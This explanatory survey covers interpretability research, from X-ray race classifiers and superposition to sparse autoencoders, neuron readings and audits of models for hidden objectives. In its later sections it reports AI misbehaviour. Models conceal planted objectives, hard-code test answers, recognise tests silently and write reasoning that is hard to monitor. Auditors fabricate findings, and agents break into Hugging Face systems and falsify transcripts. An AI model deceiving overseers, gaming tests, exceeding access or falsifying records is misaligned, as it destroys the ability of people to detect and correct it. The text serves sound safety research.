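*RadDiff* (2026) examined chest X-rays using software that describes in words how two sets of images differ. It compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled white with those it had confidently labelled Asian, and attributed the classifier's success largely to non-biological factors. But the classifier does not necessarily use the differences that the software describes.

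These partial explanations do not fully account for an AUC of 0.99. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues still described the exact mechanisms of such predictions as unclear in *AI alignment in medical imaging* (August 2026).

A network that can detect race does not necessarily use it for diagnosis. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, could predict race from the representations of six image models with an average AUC of 0.83. When they removed the part of each representation that a weighted sum could use to predict race, the AUC for findings such as pneumonia fell by only 0.0015. Removing the signal for heart failure in the same way lowered it by 0.018. This method does not remove more complicated encodings, and a small neural network could still predict race from what was left with an AUC of 0.91. The models' accuracy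 also differed between racial groups by far more than 0.0015, so removing the signal for race would not make them equally accurate for all groups.

### Training on the invisible part alone

With X-rays, researchers can only remove parts of the image and check whether the signal survives. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues instead built a dataset in which only patterns that people can't see would lead to the right answers.

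Their method uses adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. In the dog-and-cat example, moving each of the 3,072 numbers by 2 against the arrangement turns a typical dog into a typical cat as far as the neuron is concerned. The picture still looks like a dog. The experiment had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes.
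2. Pick a new class at random for each training photograph, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. Calculate how the network's loss for "cat" depends on each pixel, and adjust the pixels, not the weights, to lower it. A limit on the total change keeps the picture looking the same.
4. Label the altered picture "cat".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, then test it on normal photographs with their true labels.

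To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with random labels. The second network still classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained in the usual way.

In a second, more convincing version, the new class followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, got the label of the next class on the list. The visible patterns now predicted the labels perfectly. A network that learned only those patterns would score 0% on normal photographs, but this one scored 43.7%.

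Ilyas and colleagues concluded that normal photographs contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that this would explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others, since the networks would have learned the same patterns from similar data. Ilyas's team also removed such features from the training images. Networks trained on the resulting images were harder to fool but less accurate on normal photographs.

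"Imperceptible" may be slightly too strong even here. The same 2020 paper describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images.

### Are these features real?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) objects that non-robust features are useful only for supervised training. Li and colleagues tested them with contrastive learning, with training to fill in hidden parts of an image, and with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Non-robust features were of little use in any of these, while features that survive small changes to an image transferred well. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to supervised training.

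This narrows the original claim but does not overturn it. The second network could classify unaltered photographs, so those photographs must contain something it had learned to detect. But a pattern in the object itself, such as the texture of fur, should also help with other training tasks, and Li's results suggest that many of these patterns are not in the object itself.

A rival explanation is that the weakness lies in the network. A network may store many features in overlapping sets of neurons, which is called superposition. An attacker could then slightly activate many unrelated features whose small overlaps with "cat" add up. In 2025, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis reported that changing the amount of overlap in small artificial networks changed how easy they were to fool, and that training the networks to resist attack reduced the overlap. They also found the second effect in a standard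 image network. Overlap can explain why a new network could learn from the relabelled pictures only if networks trained on similar photographs tend to overlap their features in similar ways.

Both accounts may be right about different images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses in one network's weights. On this view, a successful attack is not in itself evidence of a hidden pattern in the data.

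### Faces and judges' decisions

Sometimes people can put a pattern into words after a network has found it. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a network to predict from mugshots which defendants in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, a judge would jail before trial. The pixels accounted for up to half of the variation in these decisions that an algorithm could predict. According to *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, an earlier version of the study, people who guessed from the same mugshots did significantly worse than the network, so the pattern was not simply one that everybody already knew.

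To find out what the network had detected, the researchers used an image generator to gradually change faces in ways that raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail. They showed the results to people and asked what had changed. More than 30% of participants said that one face looked better groomed, according to Bocconi University. The procedure produced a second description, "heavy-faced".

The researchers then checked these descriptions against the real decisions. Both qualities were correlated with who went to jail, even after accounting for demographics and for facial features that psychologists had already studied. Ludwig and Mullainathan also report that experts had not known about either correlation. The correlation with grooming doesn't prove that grooming itself sways judges, because a well-groomed defendant may also have a steadier life or better clothes in court, and the judge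 may be responding to those.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for concepts that human players might not know. Each candidate concept was a direction in the network's representation, along with chess positions that strongly expressed it.

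The researchers first discarded any concept that didn't fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, or that didn't help a weaker version of AlphaZero play better after training on positions that illustrated the concept. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve some of the remaining positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and attempted a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first.

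The grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can understand the concepts, even though they had not recognized them before. But four players is a small sample, and practice on difficult positions might help even without a new concept. The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than a definition, and a player can get better at finding AlphaZero's moves this way without being able to say what the positions have in common.

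### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

The most explicit description concerns a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. The company Prima Mente built a classifier that detects the disease from loose fragments of DNA in the blood, using data from 81 people, about half of them patients. The classifier is based on Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from human DNA sequences and the chemical marks attached to them. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers worked out what information the classifier was using.

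When the researchers broke the model's representation into separate features, nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected the chemical marks to matter most, since earlier studies had linked those to the disease.

To test this description, the researchers discarded the large model and built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone. They started with 2,478 measurements, seven for each of 354 regions of DNA, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. On 25 people from a separate study, the classifier had an AUC of 0.78. Similar classifiers based on the chemical marks or on the types of cell the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54. A classifier that combined all three kinds of measurement scored 0.84, but only 0.51 on data about Parkinson's disease, so it was apparently not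 detecting brain disease in general.

These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 25 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for chemical marks, so the advantage of fragment length could be due to chance. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease, and that only laboratory experiments could establish a biological cause.

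## How patterns are stored and which tools read them

Goodfire's researchers could tell that the Alzheimer's classifier relied on fragment length because they had first split the model's representation into separate features. They would not have learned this from the model's 7 billion parameters alone.

### Why the parameters are not enough

Anyone can download an open model, print every weight and record every internal number, but a single weight means little by itself. If the weight between two neurons is 0.3, the second neuron's total input rises by 0.3 whenever the first neuron's output rises by 1. Whether this helps the model process horses or grammar depends on what activates the first neuron, which is determined by all the weights below it, and on what the layers above do with the second neuron's output. Hinton could read the first layer of the family-tree network because each input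 unit stood for a named person. In a large model, only the inputs and the final outputs have names, and dozens of layers can lie between them.

A simple way to find out what a neuron detects is to run the network on many inputs and see which ones activate the neuron most strongly. If they are all pictures of dogs, the neuron probably detects dogs. This works well if each neuron responds to only one pattern.

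### Neurons with several jobs

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated. A well-known example, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who sees only that this neuron is active can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and switching the neuron off to remove one response also removes the other.

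Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. They scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

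### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, which would let a network store more features than it has neurons. Two internal numbers are enough to store three features if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

$$\text{rain} = (1,\ 0) \qquad \text{violins} = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad \text{taxes} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When a text mentions one of these topics, the network adds that topic's direction to the two numbers. A later layer detects a topic by multiplying each of the two numbers by the matching entry in that topic's direction and adding the products. If only one topic is present, the sum is 1 for that topic and −0.5 for each of the other two.

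| Topics in the text | Internal numbers | Rain reading | Violins reading | Taxes reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rain and violins | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU neurons turn negative totals into zero, so the later layer gets exactly the right answer for a text about rain alone. When rain and violins occur together, both readings drop to half strength. When all three occur, the directions cancel, and the numbers are the same as for a text that mentions none of them. These errors are called interference.

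If each topic appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more coincide in only about 3 texts in 10,000, so the network can store a third feature and only very rarely make errors as a result. If each appeared in half of all texts, two or more would coincide half the time, and it would probably be better to store only two features without interference. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active. It also produces polysemantic neurons. The second number in the example is positive for violins and negative for taxes, so a person who examined it alone would find that it represents two unrelated topics.

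The popular explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a tighter arrangement, with five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together can be misread as "apple". It also describes an experiment in which Anthropic had a tiny network store 400 features in only 30 neurons. Features interfere much less in larger representations. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03, so ten other active features disturb a reading by about 0.1. With 1,000 others active, the disturbance would be about as large as the feature itself.

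A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can also store features in directions that don't line up with its neurons. Two features at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) don't overlap, yet the first neuron responds equally to both.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap across neurons, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's representations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For a representation $x$, it computes

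$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

and training lowers the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The list $f$ gives the activity of each feature and is several times as long as $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. As in Le's autoencoder, the loss combines the error in the rebuilt version, $\hat{x}$, with a penalty on activity. Here the penalty keeps the number of active features small. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

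The autoencoder learns features without being told what they should be, and researchers name each one afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most. They can also activate a feature artificially, and Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that this changes the model's behaviour in predictable ways. A larger dictionary reveals finer distinctions than a small one.

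The rebuilt representation never quite matches the original, partly because of the penalty itself. With λ = 0.1, a feature whose true value is 1 comes out at 0.95, because the last 0.05 would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. Interference adds to the error. In the example above, an encoder that uses the three directions reads rain and violins at 0.5 each, so the autoencoder rebuilds a list with half the correct values. No other weights for such a one-step encoder would read every one-topic and two-topic text correctly. When researchers trace how a model reached an answer, they have to include this unexplained remainder as an error term, and it may contain something important.

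The dictionary can also mislead people about the features it does contain. Suppose one feature detects words that start with S and another detects "snake". Describing "snake" takes both features, but the penalty is lower if the snake feature also carries the first-letter information. The S feature then doesn't activate on "snake", although its other examples suggest that it detects every word starting with S. Researchers call this absorption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, lists further problems, including duplicate features, features that never activate, and dictionaries that change when training restarts from different random weights.

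### Google DeepMind's change of aim

Many researchers once hoped that such dictionaries would lead to a complete account of how a model works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up that aim during 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, uses whatever method works, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real problem.

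The team had already published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Other groups had also found that methods trained on labelled examples often did better, so the effort of building a dictionary is hard to justify when someone already knows which pattern to look for. Another reason was the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

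Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. Their dictionaries can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, which a classifier trained on labels cannot do.

### The case for reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this work had started from a mistake and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic cases. He had helped create one of those cases in 2019, when he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car where it would not interfere. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons to recover the car.

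Cammarata's most persuasive evidence comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable. He added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or its training data, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons can't have been the main problem if the same number was enough after the change. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car and larger ones had a separate neuron for each kind, but unrelated things did not end up sharing a neuron.

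For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He suggests that many jobs that look unrelated developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected an arbitrary mixture of "iy" and "do it yourself".

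In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion from November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero at every step raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, this would lower the probability the model typically gives the correct next token by about 6%. The strong activations evidently account for most of the model's performance on ordinary text, but an average over ordinary text can hide damage to how the model handles rare patterns.

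Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, since almost any description that mentions ships will separate passages about ships from other passages. Two other tests were more demanding. In one, a model used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activity token by token, and the simulation undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. In the other, the agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

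### What a neuron contributes

A neuron's role includes both the inputs that activate it and what it adds to the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer of the model reads and adds to. In an Anthropic fellowship project, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output links these seemingly unrelated questions, since it pushes the model towards "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

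In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron that never does this could still serve different purposes in different texts, so the figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single job, and it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread across many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

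Their companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

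### Circuits made of neurons

Before Goodfire's articles appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoders on equal terms in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of components that together produce one behaviour. The model's task was to make a verb agree with its subject, for example by continuing "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" instead of "do".

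To test a circuit, the researchers fix every component outside it at its average activity and measure how strongly the model still prefers the correct verb. They score the result as faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model and 0 means it does no better than the model with every component averaged. If the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. They also run the reverse test, averaging only the components in the circuit. This should destroy the preference, and if it doesn't, other parts of the model can do the same job.

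In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to get close to a perfect result on both tests, which is similar to the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured each block of neurons after the model had mixed their outputs together. Measuring them before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap.

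Arora and colleagues also traced how a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city, a task with an unstated intermediate step. Small groups of neurons represented the step from the city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer. Researchers can therefore use neurons to find a step that the model does not write down, although both tasks are far simpler than most uses of language models.

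### Objections to the neuron findings

Cammarata himself warns that the 90% figure depends on which activations are counted, since including weak ones gives a neuron more jobs. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines, which a strict judge could call several jobs. An automated check wrongly reported unrelated jobs for the same neuron because it covered only the preceding text and not the next word, which was often "boat".

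The number of neurons a model needs per token also depends on its size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's pruning test on 23 open models and measured the share of neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needs about 20 times as many per token.

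| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The same analysis found that Goodfire's test had not pruned one expert, which processes every token. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, it needs 12%. These corrections make a complete explanation look much longer, but they don't refute the claim that individual neurons are readable. Even if every neuron had an accurate description, an account of one token in the largest Gemma model would run to 286,000 entries. Arora's circuits are much smaller because they explain one choice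 between two verb forms, while the pruning test has to preserve everything that goes into the prediction.

A further objection is that a neuron that seems to respond to one pattern in ordinary web pages may behave differently on other kinds of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory should predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and that an explanation of a model should reveal more than reading the prompt would. It suggests testing models on text such as gibberish, made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

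Both sides may be partly right about superposition. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, the numbers passed between layers, because the need to save space is greater there. Linsefors does not expect it in the neurons, where interference would add too much noise. Features could then overlap in the residual stream even if nearly every neuron represented only one feature. This would fit the entangled tokens that Zur and colleagues proposed to explain the owl experiments.

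Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the dispute. It sells interpretability tools, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. However, researchers can check most of the claims on open models, as inneratom-ai did.

### The Jacobian lens

Another group of tools translates the residual stream into words without first searching for basic units. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the numbers at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step, which normally converts the last layer's numbers into a score for every token. This method assumes that the numbers mean the same thing in every layer, and its output for early layers is mostly nonsense.

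The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the changes between layers. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final layer would change if each number at an earlier layer rose slightly. The lens averages these tables:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

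where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's version at the same or a later position. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts. To read a particular representation, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's final step. The result is a ranking of the words that this representation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

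The lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model only counted. As it did, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" although the model had not written that it suspected a test.

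Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one context, but it can also hide a number that matters. Suppose the slope of the "yes" score with respect to a number is 2 in half of all contexts and −2 in the other half. The average is zero, so the lens shows no effect, even though the number affects the answer every time. The basic lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next word.

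*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the reading mathematically as an expectation over the model's future outputs. The reading therefore lists words the model is likely to produce, which may differ from the information the model is using. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that researchers have tested whether a model uses a concept by swapping it for another inside the model.

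An improved version, the J++ lens, removes some of the noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that certain token positions contribute very noisy slopes. Their method groups similar representations, computes a separate average for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

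### From internal numbers to sentences

Natural language autoencoders can express "the user seems to be a nurse who is testing me", which a ranking of single words can't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a list of internal numbers and writes a description of them. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards both copies for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers.

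During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. They checked these findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable. It rewards any text that helps the second copy rebuild the numbers. That text could be a false sentence that usually accompanies the right numbers, or it could carry a hidden code in the choice of words. The preference for owls also passed between two copies of one model. The descriptions become more informative during training, but any particular sentence may still be wrong.

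### Anthropic's change of aim

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a shift similar to Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text has gone better.

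This is urgent partly because people may soon learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators also need to know why a model misbehaved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. As Henry notes, the agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those they evaluated. The investigators' 91-page report never mentions the model's internal activity.

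Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text as the basis for monitors on its deployed models. But according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

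## Whether an identified pattern is the right one

Most interpretability tools produce a description whether or not it is true, and researchers have no known answer to check it against when a network learned the pattern by itself. They therefore test the tools on cases where they already know something about the answer, such as a network they have scrambled or a behaviour they have planted.

### Scrambling the network

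The simplest attribution map uses the same kind of slope as training, but for the input instead of the weights. For each pixel, it shows how much the score for "horse" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. These maps look grainy, so researchers have invented many variants that produce cleaner pictures.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and recomputed the map after each layer. Randomized layers contain nothing the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't have been showing what those layers do. The plain slope map changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way down, barely changed when the higher layers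 were random and still outlined the object. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that a simple edge detector, which involves no training, produces similar pictures.

In 2020, Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf explained why several map methods ignore the later layers. If a method passes only positive contributions backwards through the layers, the map soon barely depends on its starting point. Suppose each step back turns a pair of numbers $(x, y)$ into $(2x+y,\ x+2y)$. The map for "horse" starts from (1, 0) and the map for "car" from (0, 1). After one step they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are easy to tell apart. After four steps they are (41, 40) and (40, 41), so two maps meant to explain different answers look almost identical.

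Alexander Binder and colleagues, who include developers of one of the affected methods, also criticised the scrambling test in 2022. They argued that scrambling the top layers does not change the activity in the lower layers, so even a good map should keep some of its shape. They also found that the usual way of scoring the test favours noisy maps, because noise bears little resemblance to anything else.

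Even a map that passes the test may mislead, since passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can be no better than guessing for predicting whether a change to one feature would change the output. In a 2022 experiment, Adebayo and others found that maps did little to help users detect a shortcut they did not already suspect. The horse classifier is a convincing case mainly because the researchers checked the map by editing the pictures.

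### Audits with a known answer

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a blind audit of a language model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They had trained the model to do whatever reward models, the programs that score answers during training, would rate highly, even when the ratings were flawed. The flaws were fictional, and the model learned about them from invented documents. One was that reward models gave higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, even when it didn't belong. The researchers then trained the model not to admit its objective.

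Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the objective. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others had its weights and training data. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders to analyse the model's internal numbers, but they also searched the training data and prompted the model to behave in revealing ways, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

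A fresh copy of an AI system can repeat an audit, which people can't do once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same challenge to an AI agent, which succeeded in 42% of its attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that agents with natural language autoencoders could succeed at such an audit even without the training data.

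Shone and Dunlap used repeated audits to measure what neuron readings add. The figures appear in an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The researchers collected 68 LoRA adapters, small additions that change a model's behaviour. Fifty-eight had a hidden behaviour and ten were clean. An auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

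| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, plus pushing the model along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One adapter made the model bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using descriptions of how each adapter had been trained, so the grades depend on the same model's judgement.

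Reading internal numbers helped much less in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and trained the models to be much less candid. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses per audit, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote many passages of plain text for the audited model to continue.

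Tools that read or altered internal numbers raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents that described it. The hardest models had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On those, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The two studies used different auditors and targets, so the gap between 75% and 58% doesn't establish that neurons are the better tool.

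In one AuditBench case, a model wrote programs that contained the answers to the test cases instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, a good lead, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. An accurate description of a feature is useful only if the investigator can work out what it implies.

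### From planted behaviours to natural ones

If a method misses a behaviour that someone planted in a model and can describe in a sentence, it is not very reassuring when the same method finds nothing in another model.

A method that finds planted behaviours may not work as well on patterns that arise naturally, because fine-tuning changes the weights in an unusually concentrated way. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates planted behaviours by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeping only the main direction of the difference. A pattern that formed gradually during the original training may be spread much more widely, and no earlier version of the model lacks only that pattern. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit for this reason.

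Planted patterns also make an auditor's task easier because researchers already know the answer. If they check the auditor's guesses, it can make ten and need only one good one. With a natural pattern, the auditor has to decide which guess to believe, and an auditor that has practised only on models with planted patterns may be too ready to report one. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) found that an auditor rewarded for each investigation separately learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. They had better results when a judge compared pairs of investigations, but they still had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare.

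### Adding on a clock

Another way to get an answer key is to train a small network on a task that mathematicians understand completely, as Neel Nanda and colleagues did in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their network learned modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, here 113. For example, 100 + 20 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 7. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of 113. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to answer the rest correctly.

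The method found inside the network uses trigonometry. On a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, the number 100 sits at 318.6° and 20 sits at 63.7°. Adding the angles gives 382.3°, which is one full turn plus 22.3°. That is the position of 7, the remainder when 100 + 20 is divided by 113.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, so it combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

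$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

In this example, the formula gives 0.750 × 0.443 − (−0.662) × 0.897 = 0.925, the cosine of 22.3°. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by the cosine of the angle between $c$ and the sum, so the right answer, 7, scores 1.

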